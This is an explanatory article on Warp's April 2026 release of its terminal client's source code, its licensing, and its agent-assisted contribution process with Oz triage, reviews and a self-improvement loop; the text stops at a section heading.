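# Warp's open-source terminal: the April 2026 release, OpenAI's sponsorship and development by AI agents

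## What Warp is and what it released in April 2026

Warp is a terminal program for software developers, made by a New York company of the same name. On 28 April 2026 the company published the source code of the client, the part of Warp that runs on the user's machine, but kept its server code closed. It also invited outsiders to help develop the client. In this arrangement, AI agents do most of the planning, coding and testing, while people supply ideas and check the results. Warp (2026) announced in its press release that OpenAI is the founding sponsor of the public code repository and that OpenAI's GPT models power the agents working there.

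### Terminals, agents and repositories

A terminal is a program in which a user types text commands to a computer and reads the results. Developers use one to run their programs, move files and log in to other machines. The terminal passes the commands to a second program, the shell, which runs them and returns the output for the terminal to display. Warp is a terminal that works with the common shells (bash, zsh and fish). Developers also type passwords and other secrets into a terminal, and many refuse to type them into a program whose code they cannot inspect.

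A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps towards a goal. Its harness is the software that gives the model tools, context and limits. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses that developers can run from a terminal, so a company that makes terminals has an interest in them.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, the site where Warp and most other open projects keep their code. A repository holds a project's code and files along with each file's revision history, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. An issue is a public report of a bug or a request for a feature. A pull request is a proposal to merge a changed version of the code into the main one. GitHub's *About pull requests* recommends using them because others can review the changes and ask for corrections before the merge. A fork is a separate copy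 of a repository that its owner can change without affecting the original. People fork a project to prepare a pull request or to develop the software in ways its owners won't.

### From a Mac terminal to a platform for agents

Zach Lloyd, a former principal engineer for Google Sheets and the Google Docs suite, founded Warp in 2020. Plushcap's *Warp on HN* dates the public beta, which ran only on Macs, to 5 April 2022. Lloyd announced it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Posting as zachlloyd (2022), he complained in *Show HN* that terminals had barely changed and that after twenty years of programming he still found it hard to copy a command's output. Warp grouped each command with its output, so that a user could copy or share the pair, and its input area behaved like a code editor. The beta's only AI feature suggested commands. The beta required users to log in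 and collected usage data, which Lloyd justified by the team features he hoped companies would pay for. Lloyd says Warp dropped the login requirement for ordinary terminal use some years later.

Two technical choices from that period are relevant to the later release. Warp wrote the program in the programming language Rust but found no stable Rust toolkit for drawing windows and text through the graphics chip. According to a Warp engineering post, the company therefore built its own user-interface framework with Nathan Sobo, co-founder of the Atom text editor, who had already started one. For the underlying terminal, Warp drew on Alacritty, an open-source project. Lloyd said on Hacker News that Alacritty's developers had helped with the integration, and one of them confirmed giving early feedback.

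Warp later released Linux and Windows versions, and agents became central to the product. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investor in Warp, Lloyd said the product began as a modern reimagining of the terminal and became "a terminal with agents built in". Warp calls it an agentic development environment, or ADE. Users can work with Warp's built-in agent or run others, including Claude Code and Codex, in the same window. Warp said in April 2026 that nearly one million developers used it.

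On 10 February 2026, Warp launched Oz, a cloud platform for running many coding agents at once, away from the developer's laptop (Warp, 2026). A team defines an environment with a software container, one or more repositories and some startup commands, then launches agents into it by hand, on a schedule or from another program. Each run produces a link that colleagues can use to watch and steer the agent. Lloyd explained in *Introducing Oz* that customers pay in credits, which cover both the AI model and the computing time. He also described PowerFixer, an internal tool that let Warp's engineers go through new GitHub issues, remove duplicates and send agents to fix the rest. The public repository now uses a much larger version of that idea.

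By the time of the release, Warp no longer sold the terminal itself. Lloyd told Hacker News readers, "We don't monetize the terminal at all." Warp's income comes from its agent and from Oz.

### The long-deferred promise

In the April 2026 announcement, Lloyd writes that when Warp first launched, "the plan was always to open source the client", and Warp cites its Show HN post in support. That post, from 2022, described open-sourcing the whole client only as a possibility. Warp planned to open-source its user-interface framework first, "and then parts and potentially all of our client".

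Most of the argument over that possibility took place in discussion #400 on Warp's GitHub page. The user who opened it did not want to depend on a terminal that a single company could change or withdraw, though they had no objection to closed software as such. They suggested that Warp legally commit to publishing the code at some milestone, such as ten million installs. Alternatively, Warp could publish it immediately under a very restrictive licence that let hobbyists compile and patch the program but barred anyone from redistributing or reselling it.

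Lloyd leaned towards the second. His "current best guess" was "a more restrictive license", and he asked users how they would feel about one, though he said the company's needs would ultimately decide. He was less worried about the parts that others could build on, such as themes, command completions and the interface framework, and expected to open those along the way. He wanted the framework to run on more than one operating system first, so that its design could settle before outsiders relied on it. Warp also said in the thread that it would never charge for anything a terminal already did, but might charge companies for features that cost it money to run, such as an unlimited searchable command history.

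Some users were sympathetic. One wrote that a sustainable business mattered more than immediate publication and that paid security audits might reassure people better. Another suggested copying the editor Onivim 2, where code written by employees passed to a free licence after 18 months. A third user, in the most carefully argued reply, rejected any halfway licence. This user wrote that people who build on a terminal need the right to patch it, fix its security holes and keep it alive if the company abandons it, and that permission only to read the source gives them none of those rights. The same user thought it "completely reasonable" to keep the server proprietary and sell collaborative features. Warp eventually adopted a similar arrangement.

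In 2022 Warp planned to open-source its framework first and perhaps its client later, but four years on it had not completed even the first step. An old licence file in its repository described the program as closed-source and left open whether that would ever change. After three years of waiting, the user who had started discussion #400 wrote in a later copy of Warp's thread that the code would probably never appear in any form. The last README before the release (the introductory file that visitors to a repository see first) still repeated the 2022 plan almost word for word and added that the server would stay closed "for now". According to FOSS Force's *After Years of Teasing, Warp Finally Goes Open Source*, hardly anybody believed the promise by then, though the program had always been free of charge.

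### What Warp published, and what it kept

In the end, Warp released the framework and the client together. According to the new README, the framework's two packages, `warpui_core` and `warpui`, are under the MIT licence, and the rest of the repository is under the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3 (AGPL).

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, even inside a closed product, provided the copyright and licence notice stays with it. The AGPL also permits use, modification and sale, but anyone who distributes a modified version, or lets other people use one over a network, must provide its source code under the same licence. The network condition distinguishes the AGPL from the older GPL. The MIT licence and the AGPL are both ordinary open-source licences, though Lloyd had once expected something more restrictive.

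Open core is a business model in which a company makes part of its product open source and keeps the part that earns money closed.

| Part of Warp | What it does | Status at the release |
|---|---|---|
| Client application | The terminal, with its screens for agents, accounts, settings and Warp Drive | Public, AGPL v3 |
| `warpui_core`, `warpui` | Draw the interface | Public, MIT |
| Server | Syncs data and passes requests to AI models | Closed |
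| Warp Agent harness | Assembles what the built-in agent sends to a model | Closed |
| Oz | Runs and coordinates agents in the cloud | Closed |
| Warp Drive storage | Keeps shared notebooks and commands in sync | Closed |
| Earlier development history | Records changes made before the release | Unpublished |

The public repository contains more than 60 Rust packages, according to its engineering guide. They cover terminal emulation, login, settings and the client side of the AI features, with versions for macOS, Windows and Linux. Outsiders can build a working program from this code, though not quite the one Warp ships. The official builds load their configuration through a tool in a private repository, and without it they compile but crash at startup. zerx-lab, which makes the community fork *OpenWarp*, therefore tells its users to build `warp-oss`, a separate open-source variant in the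 same public repository.

Warp Drive is a shared space where a team saves notebooks and reusable commands, which Warp advertises that it keeps in sync across the team. FOSS Force lists Drive among the parts that remain proprietary, but the engineering guide shows a folder for Drive and cloud synchronisation inside the published application. The part Warp withheld is the hosted service that stores the shared material. The Oz platform is a commercial product and stayed closed, although Warp has published some of the skills, or reusable instructions, that its agents follow.

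The built-in agent is also split between the client and Warp's servers. Its panels and controls are in the client. When the user sends a prompt, the client forwards it to the servers, where the harness adds the system instructions, the earlier conversation and the tools, calls the model, and streams the answer back. Warp's *Custom inference endpoint* documentation describes these steps, which apply even to customers who bring their own model provider. The public code therefore shows how the agent looks on screen but not how Warp instructs it. In May 2026 Warp was still only planning to add a small harness to the open repository that would connect directly to models on the user's own machine.

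The release also leaves out Warp's old development history, a smaller omission, though some people had wanted it. In meetpateltech's Hacker News thread, *Warp is now open-source*, one commenter would have liked to go back about five years, to when Warp was just a terminal, and build from there without the AI. Another, who had once released a private program's code, was not surprised that the history was missing, because checking the current files before publication had been tedious enough without checking every past version too.

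Before the release, the repository had been public for years as a place to report issues, but it held no client code. When a Hacker News reader wondered how a project could collect 29,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) within two hours, Lloyd replied that it already had a significant number before that day. The star count is therefore a poor measure of how people received the open code.

### What else changed on launch day

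Warp shipped three product changes with the code. It expanded its support for open-weight models, such as Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A new setting, "auto (open)", picks the open model Warp judges best for a task. Users still accessed these models through Warp's servers, and several people in the launch discussion on Warp's GitHub page asked for a way to connect their own models.

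The interface also became adjustable. Users can now run Warp as a plain terminal, add a few tools for working with agents, such as a file tree and a view of code changes, or turn on the full ADE with its built-in agents. Lloyd mentioned a single switch that turns off all the AI features, for people who only wanted the terminal.

Finally, Warp added a settings file, which it called "long-overdue". It stores preferences in a text file that users can move between machines and that agents can edit as easily as people can.

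## How a change gets from an idea to merged code

Anyone can propose a change to Warp's client. The proposal starts as an issue on GitHub, and the code for it then has to pass two reviews, the first by an Oz agent and the second by a Warp employee. Warp sets out the rules in its CONTRIBUTING guide, a file that open projects usually keep for newcomers. The company has revised the guide since the release. By 19 June 2026 it described this route:

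| Step | Who acts |
|---|---|
| File an issue | Contributor |
| Triage: sort the issue and look for duplicates | Oz agent |
| Apply a readiness label | Warp employee, or the Oz agent for some bugs |
| Write a product spec and a tech spec (features only) | Contributor |
| Write the code, test it and open a pull request | Contributor, with or without a coding agent, or an Oz agent on request |
| First review | Oz agent |
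| Second review | Warp engineer who knows that part of the code |
| Automated tests and merge | Warp |

### From issue to readiness label

Contributors first search for an existing report. If they find none, they file a new issue from a template. For a bug, Warp asks for the steps that reproduce it, the expected and actual behaviour, and the versions of Warp and the operating system. For a feature, it asks people to describe the user's problem before they propose a solution. The `/feedback` command inside Warp opens a public issue with logs and details of the user's machine already attached.

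A new issue triggers a GitHub Action, an automated job that starts an Oz agent. The agent reads the report, searches the code for a likely cause and suggests a direction for the fix. It saves its findings in a file, which an ordinary program fetches and uses to update GitHub. That handover appears in the commit notes under captainsafia's *docs(readme): trim README and split details into docs/* (2026), a pull request in `oz-for-oss`, the repository where Warp publishes its workflow code.

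Warp's *triage-issue-local* contains the agent's instructions for this repository. The agent must label each issue by the part of the program it concerns, such as tabs or keyboard input, and by how easily someone could reproduce the problem. It may ask the reporter at most two questions, and only if the answers would change a label, who should handle the issue, or the agent's confidence that the bug is real. Because anyone can read the thread, it must not ask for passwords, access tokens or the names of private repositories.

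None of those labels permits anyone to start work. Warp has four others for that purpose:

- `ready-to-spec` means that Warp understands the problem but the design is still open, so a contributor may write a spec. Warp reserves it for feature requests.
- `ready-to-implement` means that a contributor may write the code.
- `needs-mocks` means that everyone must wait for Warp to produce pictures of the intended design.
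- `warp:reserved-internal` means that Warp is keeping the work for its own team. Oz rejects outside pull requests for such issues.

Active discussion of a feature request doesn't count as approval to build it. The labels don't reserve an issue for anyone, so several people may work on the same one, and reviewers are supposed to choose the best implementation. Warp suggests that contributors avoid duplicate effort by looking for unclaimed issues on its live dashboard of agent activity.

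Warp describes readiness as its team's decision, and according to its README, a maintainer reviews each issue and decides on a label. For bugs, though, the triage agent has instructions to apply `ready-to-implement` itself if the report makes the bug reproducible and the likely fix looks narrow enough to need no spec, mock-up or long investigation. An agent can therefore open a simple bug to outside work before any employee has looked at it. A wrong label at this stage mostly wastes a contributor's time, because outside code needs more than a label to reach the product.

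### Specs before features

A contributor who takes up a `ready-to-spec` issue writes two documents before any code and submits them as a pull request. The product spec describes what the user should experience, but not how the program will achieve it. Its core is a numbered list of testable behaviours. The list has to cover awkward cases as well as the normal one, such as what happens when the user cancels halfway, loses the network connection or lacks permission.

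The tech spec is the plan for building the change. It describes the current code, with references to particular lines, and then the proposed changes and their trade-offs. It also has to explain how the contributor will verify each numbered behaviour from the product spec, so a reviewer can trace a test back to the requested behaviour.

Contributors can have a coding agent draft the specs using two skills that Warp supplies, `/write-product-spec` and `/write-tech-spec`. Discussion of the design happens on the pull request. Once Warp approves the specs, the code usually follows on the same pull request, though a large project may need several pull requests.

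Lloyd (2026) writes in *CEO Zach Lloyd on the Benefits of Open Sourcing Warp* that, in Warp's experience, this stage saves the most review work. If the spec is right, he writes, reviewing is easy. Otherwise the reviewer has to work out from finished code what its author meant to do, which is where Lloyd thinks maintainers burn out.

### Two reviews, with the agent first

Contributors may write the code with any coding agent or none. They can also ask the maintainers to have an Oz agent implement a ready issue. If the maintainers agree, Warp pays for the run, and the contributor doesn't need an Oz account.

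Warp expects a bug fix to come with a regression test that would have caught the bug, and complicated logic to have tests of its own. It also wants tests of whole user actions wherever the code allows them, and asks for more of these because agents do so much of the coding. Before submitting anything, contributors run a script that checks formatting, looks for common mistakes and runs the existing tests.

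For almost every change, they must also show that they tried it by hand. Screenshots from before and after are enough for a small visual fix, but a large or interactive change needs a narrated screen recording as well. An agent can produce code that passes its own tests without anyone opening the program, and the recording gives the reviewer some evidence that a person has opened it.

Every pull request has to refer to an issue. The commit notes in `oz-for-oss` describe an automatic check that looks up the issue's state and then lets the pull request through, closes it, or passes it to an agent that tries to find the matching issue. Under Warp's guide, though, people who write the code first can link or file an issue afterwards, and a maintainer can then add the missing label.

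Oz reviews the code for correctness, style, test coverage and agreement with the issue and any specs. Its review of captainsafia's README change shows the format: a short overview, a list of concerns, a count of critical and lesser problems, and a verdict. Oz found no problems and approved the change, which it had also generated.

Oz's system asks a Warp engineer to review a pull request only after Oz approves it. A contributor who has answered Oz's objections can request another review by commenting `/oz-review`, up to three times per pull request. After that, or if something seems stuck, they have to appeal to the maintainers by name. If the Warp engineer asks for changes, Oz must approve the pull request again before the engineer takes another look.

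Oz reviews code before Warp's employees do, which saves them time. It also leaves contributors to deal with Oz's mistakes, because someone whose sound code it keeps rejecting can reach a human reviewer only by appeal. A person still reviews the code Oz approves before it's merged, so bad code can be caught then.

Automated tests and the merge come last. The guide's flow chart assigns this stage to Warp's side but doesn't specify whether a person or a program performs the merge. *Set up a software factory*, Warp's instructions for other projects, leaves both the merge and the final judgement on quality to a human.

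If a contributor doesn't respond after a reviewer asks for changes, an automated process posts reminders on the seventh and tenth days and closes the pull request after about 14. Only the contributor can restart the count, by pushing new code or commenting. The rule applies only to outside contributors. Maintainers can exempt a pull request, for instance when Warp is causing the delay, and a contributor can reopen a closed one.

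Warp also bars contributors from having an agent talk to its staff for them. The company promises that "Our maintainers will always talk to you as a human". That promise covers only the maintainers, and Oz usually sends the first reply to an issue and always does the first review of the code.

### Issue #9545: dragging an image into an agent session

Lloyd's example of the process began with Sagar Dagdu, a developer who was running Claude Code inside Warp. Dagdu found that dragging an image onto the session typed the file's path as text instead of attaching the picture. Pasting the same image with Cmd+V worked. He filed issue #9545 with a video and steps to reproduce the fault. He had also read the newly public source, and he included a trace showing where the code for dragging diverged from the code for pasting.

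Oz triaged the report within minutes. It rated the bug as highly reproducible, confirmed Dagdu's explanation of the cause, identified the four source files involved, checked for duplicates and sent the issue to the right team areas.

Dagdu then submitted a fix, but it sent the image to Warp's own attachment system, so the image never reached Claude Code, the program running in the session. Lloyd doesn't mention who noticed the problem. Dagdu redesigned the feature to work like Cmd+V. Warp puts the image on the clipboard and sends the running program a paste keystroke, and the program then reads the image from the clipboard.

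Oz reviewed the new version and found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two events happen in an unlucky order. Warp reads the image file in the background. If the agent program exited before Warp finished, Warp could send the paste keystroke to the wrong place, presumably to whatever was now accepting input in that terminal. A person who tried the feature a few times would probably never see this. Oz asked for changes, and Dagdu fixed the fault.

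A Warp engineer then tried the feature and recorded a walkthrough. The engineer asked Dagdu for videos from before and after the change and commented on the code in detail. Dagdu went through several more rounds of review with both the agent and the engineer. Warp merged the pull request five days after the original report. In its *Changelog* (2026), Warp lists the feature in the release of 6 May, eight days after the company opened its code, and thanks Dagdu by his GitHub name.

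Dagdu submitted both versions of the code. He may have used an agent to write them, since he had Claude Code open when he found the bug, but Lloyd doesn't say. Oz did the triage and the first review, but didn't plan or implement the change. The plan came from Dagdu's bug report, which Lloyd describes as practically a technical spec. Lloyd picked this case himself, and it is good evidence that Oz can be useful as a reviewer, but it can't show whether Warp's agents do most of the coding.

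### Stricter rules by June

The guide did not require videos when the Warp engineer asked Dagdu for them, but it did six weeks later. Several other rules were also looser or missing in the version Warp had online on 4 May 2026, less than a week after the release.

| Subject | Guide on 4 May | Guide on 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs open to outside code | Every triaged bug | Bugs with a reproducible or otherwise usable report |
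| Work that Warp keeps for itself | No label | `warp:reserved-internal` |
| Proof of manual testing | No rule | Required |
| Changes requested by a Warp engineer | No rule on a second pass by Oz | Contributor must pass Oz again first |
| Inactive pull requests | No rule | Closed after about 14 days |
| Agents that speak for contributors | No rule | Barred |
| Regular contributors | Might become collaborators | Passage removed |

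The change to the rules for bugs probably affects the most people. In May, Warp let outside contributors submit code for any bug that had passed triage, without waiting for a label. By June, the bug report had to be good enough to act on, and a bug could need a spec if the fix was unclear.

According to the passage that Warp removed, contributors with several merged pull requests might be invited to become collaborators, who could manage labels and start Oz on a ready issue by mentioning Oz in a comment. Collaborators could also use free Oz credits for their contributions. Warp may have kept this arrangement, but newcomers no longer read about a way to become collaborators. Under the June guide, a contributor who wants a free Oz run has to ask the maintainers.

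Both versions of the guide put Oz's review before the human one, allow three re-reviews on request, require specs for features and offer free runs on approved issues. The June version also gives more help to people who have opened a pull request without an issue.

Warp doesn't explain the revisions in the guide, but Lloyd's article, from less than a month after the release, suggests a reason. He had learned that opening the product couldn't mean accepting every feature request or agent-generated patch, and he described the core team as increasingly acting as editors. He also expected the amount of code awaiting review to grow much faster than the number of people able to review it. Most of the new rules either reduce the number of pull requests that reach an employee or make each one quicker to judge.

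### How Warp corrects its agents

An agent starts each run with no memory of the complaints about its last one. Warp had this problem with an earlier internal code-review agent. In Anthropic's *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*, a webinar of 13 May 2026, Lloyd showed messages in which he and his engineers complained about the agent's noise and "stupid comments". Staff rewrote its prompt by hand after each batch of failures. This helped but was slow, and Lloyd had seen people start to ignore such agents.

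Warp's answer was to put the agent's instructions in a skill file and have a second agent improve the file. The company calls this a self-improvement loop, and it works as follows:

1. An agent does its job, such as triage, by following a base skill.
2. People correct the result where they see it, on the issue or pull request.
3. A second agent runs on a schedule, collects the corrections and compares them with what the first agent did.
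4. It proposes a small edit to the base skill and opens a pull request.
5. A person reviews the edit. If they merge it, the first agent follows the new instructions from its next run.

Warp's customer guide, *Build a self-improving agent*, lists three useful corrections for triage: a maintainer changing a label, someone reopening an issue that the agent had closed, and a comment explaining the mistake. The second agent is supposed to identify why the first one went wrong and write down a general principle. Warp prefers principles because a long list of rules fails in cases nobody foresaw. The company recommends running the second agent weekly, while Lloyd runs it daily in *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*.

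During the webinar, Lloyd demonstrated the loop on a practice repository, which he said worked like the real one. A colleague named Ben had filed an issue about an app that showed users a raw server response instead of a friendly error message. The triage agent analysed the problem reasonably well but didn't apply the `ready-to-spec` label. Ben replied on the issue that he would have expected the label, "since the design requirements are clearly defined".

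Lloyd then started the second agent by hand. It ran a script to gather recent issues with feedback, found three relevant comments by Ben, and opened a pull request that changed the triage skill. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) reports that the new text instructed the triage agent to apply `ready-to-spec` when an issue describes a real problem, even if the exact interface design is not yet settled.

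The new instruction differs from Ben's comment, which justified the label by saying that the design requirements were clear. The instruction covers cases in which the design is still open. That is closer to Warp's definition of the label, and Lloyd was satisfied that the agent had learned the right lesson. The agent may have used Ben's other two comments. Even so, it had to interpret a remark that could have misled it, with very little evidence. Lloyd acknowledged that he had told it to generalise from a small sample for the demonstration.

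Warp tries to limit the damage from a bad interpretation. Under its guide for customers, the second agent may edit only the companion file for one repository, not the shared triage skill that other projects use. The agent has to work on a separate branch and may not push directly to the main one. Warp advises reviewers to close any proposal that only patches a single odd case, and warns that a bad edit that reviewers miss makes more work than it saves. In the webinar, Lloyd also suggested gathering more feedback and having the agent double-check what it receives.

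The person who merges the edit therefore decides how the agent treats everyone's later issues. Outsiders can inspect the shared instructions, because Warp's *Build a triage agent* says the triage skill in `oz-for-oss` is the one the company runs on its own repository. But they have less say in how those instructions change, because the triage loop learns from maintainers' corrections.

Warp runs separate loops for the agents that triage issues, write specs and review code. In May, Lloyd said staff were still judging by eye whether the agents were improving, using figures such as time to merge and the number of contributors with merged code. He hoped eventually to feed those figures into the loops as well.

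## Why Warp opened its code and handed the coding to agents

Warp expects to build a better product, and build it faster, by giving its code away. Lloyd made the case on launch day in the announcement and in a companion essay, Warp's *The virtuous loop of open, automated development*, and he has kept adjusting it in interviews since. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. Writing code is no longer the bottleneck in software development. Deciding what to build and checking the result are.
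2. A community can supply more ideas and more checking than a small staff can.
3. Agents that have a project's rules and context write acceptable code for anyone who asks.
4. Each contribution improves both the product and the agents that work on it.

If all this is true, Warp gets a better product sooner by opening the code than by developing it in private.

The premises depend on one another. If writing code were still slow, more people with ideas would only lengthen the backlog. If agents wrote good code only for Warp's own engineers, outsiders would have to learn a large and difficult program before they could help. And if contributions didn't improve the agents, Warp might still benefit from opening its code, but it would have less reason to expect the benefit to grow.

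### The bottleneck and the community

Warp announced that "the biggest bottleneck to development is no longer writing code" but specifying the product and verifying its behaviour. The company said its own team couldn't do as much of either as it wanted.

Lloyd had been moving towards this view for some months. Around the start of 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Making the Case for the Terminal as AI's Workbench*, he predicted that models would solve coding within a few years and that the limit would then be how well people could express what they want. He pointed out that English is ambiguous and that people who describe an app to a model no longer state directly what the machine should do. By April he was saying the bottleneck had already arrived. *Open Questions About the Future of Software Engineering*, a DeepLearning.AI letter from about the same time, describes a similar "Product Management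 Bottleneck" as a clear trend, in which teams find it harder to decide what to build than to build it. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, places more of the difficulty in checking, and writes that the hardest job is now knowing which checks to build and how much to delegate.

In a June 2026 memo to his staff, *We are now factory engineers, not product engineers*, Lloyd counted 1,300 issues marked as ready to implement and asked what Warp was waiting for. Warp had already made the decisions on those issues but the code still didn't exist, which is awkward for the premise. Perhaps more code would only have moved the queue to the reviewers. That would be consistent with the premise, but it would also mean that Warp lacked reviewing capacity much more than it lacked ideas. On 5 November Warp published an engineering post titled "Addressing the code review bottleneck".

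A lot therefore depends on what a community can check, and Lloyd gives some good examples of gaps that a small staff couldn't fill by working longer hours. Warp's engineers mostly use Macs. He told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that they don't run the program in Chinese or constantly use input method editors, the software needed to type Chinese, Japanese or Korean on an ordinary keyboard. Within a month of the release, four outsiders had independently fixed problems with these editors across macOS, Linux and Windows. Lloyd wrote in FOSS Force that such work would realistically have sat in Warp's backlog for months. Someone else got Warp to compile on the FreeBSD operating system, in a change to 70 files. Outsiders also ran security tools over the code and found a few flaws, which Lloyd counted as a benefit because the flaws already existed.

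These people knew things that Warp's staff didn't, as the premise requires. But a community can't do every kind of checking. A user can tell whether Chinese text appears correctly, but only someone who knows the code can tell whether the fix suits the rest of the program, and only Warp can decide whether a feature belongs in its product. A Warp engineer still reviews each change, so outside help speeds Warp up only if it cuts the time that engineer spends. In response to the release, a Hacker News commenter predicted that employee review would remain the bottleneck.

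### Agents that code for anyone

Warp told prospective contributors that anyone "should have a high chance of success coding a feature correctly". In its press release, Warp also invited people who can't program. Lloyd says contributors definitely don't need to know Rust, although the client contains more than a million lines of it. He has more confidence in changes people make with agents than in changes they make without them.

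The idea is that newcomers mainly lack knowledge of the project, and that Warp has written much of this knowledge down. A contributor's agent can follow Warp's conventions by using the repository's skill files, even if the contributor hasn't learned them. To check the work, Warp's agents review the code, operate the finished program through its screen as a user would, and run tests that record video. OpenAI's customer story on Warp lists similar requirements for long-running agents, including shared memory, reproducible environments and evaluation systems.

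This can work only if the files contain what matters, including the reasons behind the program's architecture. The checks also have to catch mistakes that a contributor who can't read Rust would miss. In May, Lloyd didn't trust the checks enough to let Warp merge a change before a person had built and run it. So "acceptable" in the third premise has to mean worth a reviewer's time, which is a lower standard than ready to ship. Even so, in the June memo he called the workflow only "half-working".

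### The virtuous loop

Lloyd describes the arrangement as a flywheel. A user's idea becomes a prototype and then a shipped improvement, which attracts more users with more ideas. He argues that when development is private, a request goes through a feedback channel, triage and a roadmap before an employee may eventually build it. When development is public, the user can have an agent build a prototype, and Warp's team and other users can try it to judge whether it belongs in the product. Lloyd thinks this requires the company to publish its code and also supply agents that know how to plan, code and verify within that codebase.

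The agents should improve along with the product. Corrections feed Warp's self-improvement loop, and a busy public repository pushes Warp to fix the weak points of Oz, such as memory and the handoff of work between agents, which are also things Warp sells. In July, Lloyd told Latent Space that the terminal was a test bed for the "software factory", his newer name for an automated loop of agents that triage, write, review and ship code.

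Bad contributions can also compound. In Dev Interrupted's *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026), Dexter Horthy of the coding-tools company HumanLayer said that, unlike a car, which stops affecting the factory's work once it leaves, bad code affects every later change until someone fixes it. Aloke Desai, Warp's head of product engineering, was on the same panel and conceded that a poorly run software factory ships low-quality code that its owners then have to withdraw.

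Agents can also learn the wrong lessons from feedback. Segner reports that Warp advises assuming some feedback will be wrong, filtering whose input counts, and using only domain experts where nothing else can verify the result. Lloyd thinks a small amount of detailed feedback from an expert can help a lot, but at Warp it has to come largely from the engineers who are already busy with review.

### Why the balance shifted in 2026

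In an August 2023 interview on The Changelog, *Back to the terminal of the future*, Lloyd said that opening the code was probably in Warp's interest. He held back because he saw it as "a one-way valve", something a startup can't undo. He also hadn't chosen a licence or decided how to handle contributions, and was writing a document to work through these questions. His host objected that companies do tighten their licences later, and gave Sentry as an example. Lloyd called this good feedback, but Warp kept the client closed for more than two more years.

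Warp debated every year whether to open its code. Lloyd said in May 2026 that one worry was how to manage the repository and outside contributions. At a small company, whoever sorts the issues, answers people and reviews their patches would otherwise be building the product. Agents could now do part of this work. When asked on Hacker News what had prompted the decision, Lloyd said "the big thing" behind the timing was the management of agents.

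The agents had also got better at coding. In the Sequoia interview, Lloyd rated them at about six out of ten. They handled tasks of medium complexity if he gave them plenty of guidance, but he didn't trust them with fundamental architectural decisions. Their code compiled almost every time but still had bugs fairly often, partly because they had no good way to check whether a feature worked for the user. By May he believed that an experienced developer could no longer expect to write something better and faster than an agent, which he attributed to improvements over the previous six to nine months.

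The most important change for an open repository may have been in verification. Around January, Warp was still working on an agent that tries out the program as a user would. By May, Lloyd was listing it among the checks on outside contributions. Without it, an employee would have had to try every outside patch to find out whether it did anything useful.

Warp's announcement attributes the shift to the rise of agents, but two other things had also changed. The company's business was by then mostly in agents and Oz, so opening the terminal felt natural to Lloyd. He had also changed his mind about product design. He came from Google Docs believing that a team should decide how its product works and let users take it or leave it. He now thinks developers want tools they can alter, and he calls this one of the main reasons for the release, though it would have been a good reason in 2022 too.

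### An open alternative, and no money for a price war

Warp's second stated reason was to give developers an open alternative to the closed products of more established companies. According to the announcement, nobody offered a full-featured open environment for working with coding agents. Lloyd argues that because nobody knows what development with agents will eventually look like, the people who do it should have a say. He grants that open-source terminals exist and that Microsoft's VS Code is an open editor, but he puts Warp in a different category from both. His claim to offer an open alternative applies only to the client.

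The third reason is money. Lloyd says the release comes "fundamentally" from the wish to build a successful business. Warp has venture funding but can't compete on price or subsidise its users on a large scale, so it has to win with a better product and a more enthusiastic community.

Lloyd had learned this from experience. Warp used to sell subscriptions with a fixed monthly allowance of AI credits, which made money only if most customers left some credits unused. Customers used more and more of them, and Warp's losses grew even as its revenue rose quickly. Lloyd switched to a basic fee of $20 a month plus charges for extra credits, which brought many complaints. He could have raised more money and kept the old pricing, but he didn't think Warp could win a cost race against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

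In Tessl's *Warp goes open source, betting agents and community can outpace closed rivals* (2026), Paul Sawers says Warp aims to produce more without adding staff. Tessl sells tools for managing what coding agents know, and has a similar view of the future of software. The licence also has a business purpose, which Lloyd called "a little bit of competitive protection". He said that seeing other companies turn VS Code into closed products had heavily influenced the choice of the AGPL.

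Warp's business motive makes the release weak evidence for the four-premise argument. A company in Warp's position might have opened its client for the attention, or to show off Oz, even if it doubted that outsiders would speed up its work. The motive doesn't count against the argument, though, since a better product is also good business.

### The risks Lloyd concedes

In the virtuous-loop essay, Lloyd concedes that open development with agents could produce a "Frankenstein product", bloated with features that only a few people want. The risk comes from a benefit Warp advertises in its press release, the chance to act on the "long tail" of requests that would otherwise sit in a backlog. Some of those requests were probably there for good reason.

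His answer is that the core team becomes an editor, deciding what belongs in Warp and fitting the contributions into a coherent whole. The team keeps the right to say "not now" to a feature, however easily an agent could build it. This is sensible, but it takes staff time, because people propose more prototypes when they are easier to build, and an editor has to look at each one before turning it down.

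The other risk is that the codebase becomes "a mess of agent-generated spaghetti". Lloyd says this would have been his top concern six months earlier but no longer is. He expects well-tuned agents to manage code better than people in the long run, and he relies on Warp's practice of agreeing on specs before writing code, which he calls Spec and Verify. He says that with this process he feels better about building in public than he ever would have with human contributors alone.

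Most bug fixes don't need a spec, so specs do little to stop the codebase from becoming disordered through many small fixes, even if each is reasonable. Osmani also warns that people who stop reading code will stop understanding their software. Warp's engineers do read it for now. But by June Lloyd was looking for ways to need less human judgement, although the argument in April had been that this judgement was the scarce and valuable part of development. In a memo that month, he told engineers to treat each human intervention as something for Oz to record and make less likely next time.

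### His case to other maintainers

Lloyd thinks the same reasoning applies well beyond Warp. In his FOSS Force article, he tells other maintainers that contributors already use AI to write code, whether or not a project's owners approve, and that the open question is whether maintainers build workflows around it. He expects code to arrive faster than people can review it, so he thinks projects also need agents for triage, review, planning and implementation. He recommends this to any project whose maintenance work is outgrowing its maintainers, which he believes is most projects. Warp offers to set up such workflows through a programme called Oz for OSS, so these projects are also a potential market for his product.

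The forecast about AI-written patches is easier to accept than the conclusion. Maintainers can refuse such patches or restrict who may submit code, as some projects have done. Those who want help could use agents to sort issues and do a first review of pull requests, while people keep writing the code. That would relieve the pressure Lloyd describes without requiring them to adopt Warp's model of development. In the same article, Lloyd wrote that Warp itself was still working out how to keep scaling human review.

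## Why some developers objected, and why other projects chose differently

Most of the early objections to Warp's plan appeared in two Hacker News threads around the day of the release. Commenters there are self-selected, so their posts show which arguments people made but not how many developers agreed with them. Plenty of commenters liked Warp, and Lloyd and his colleagues replied directly to many of the others.

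### Volunteers and a company's product

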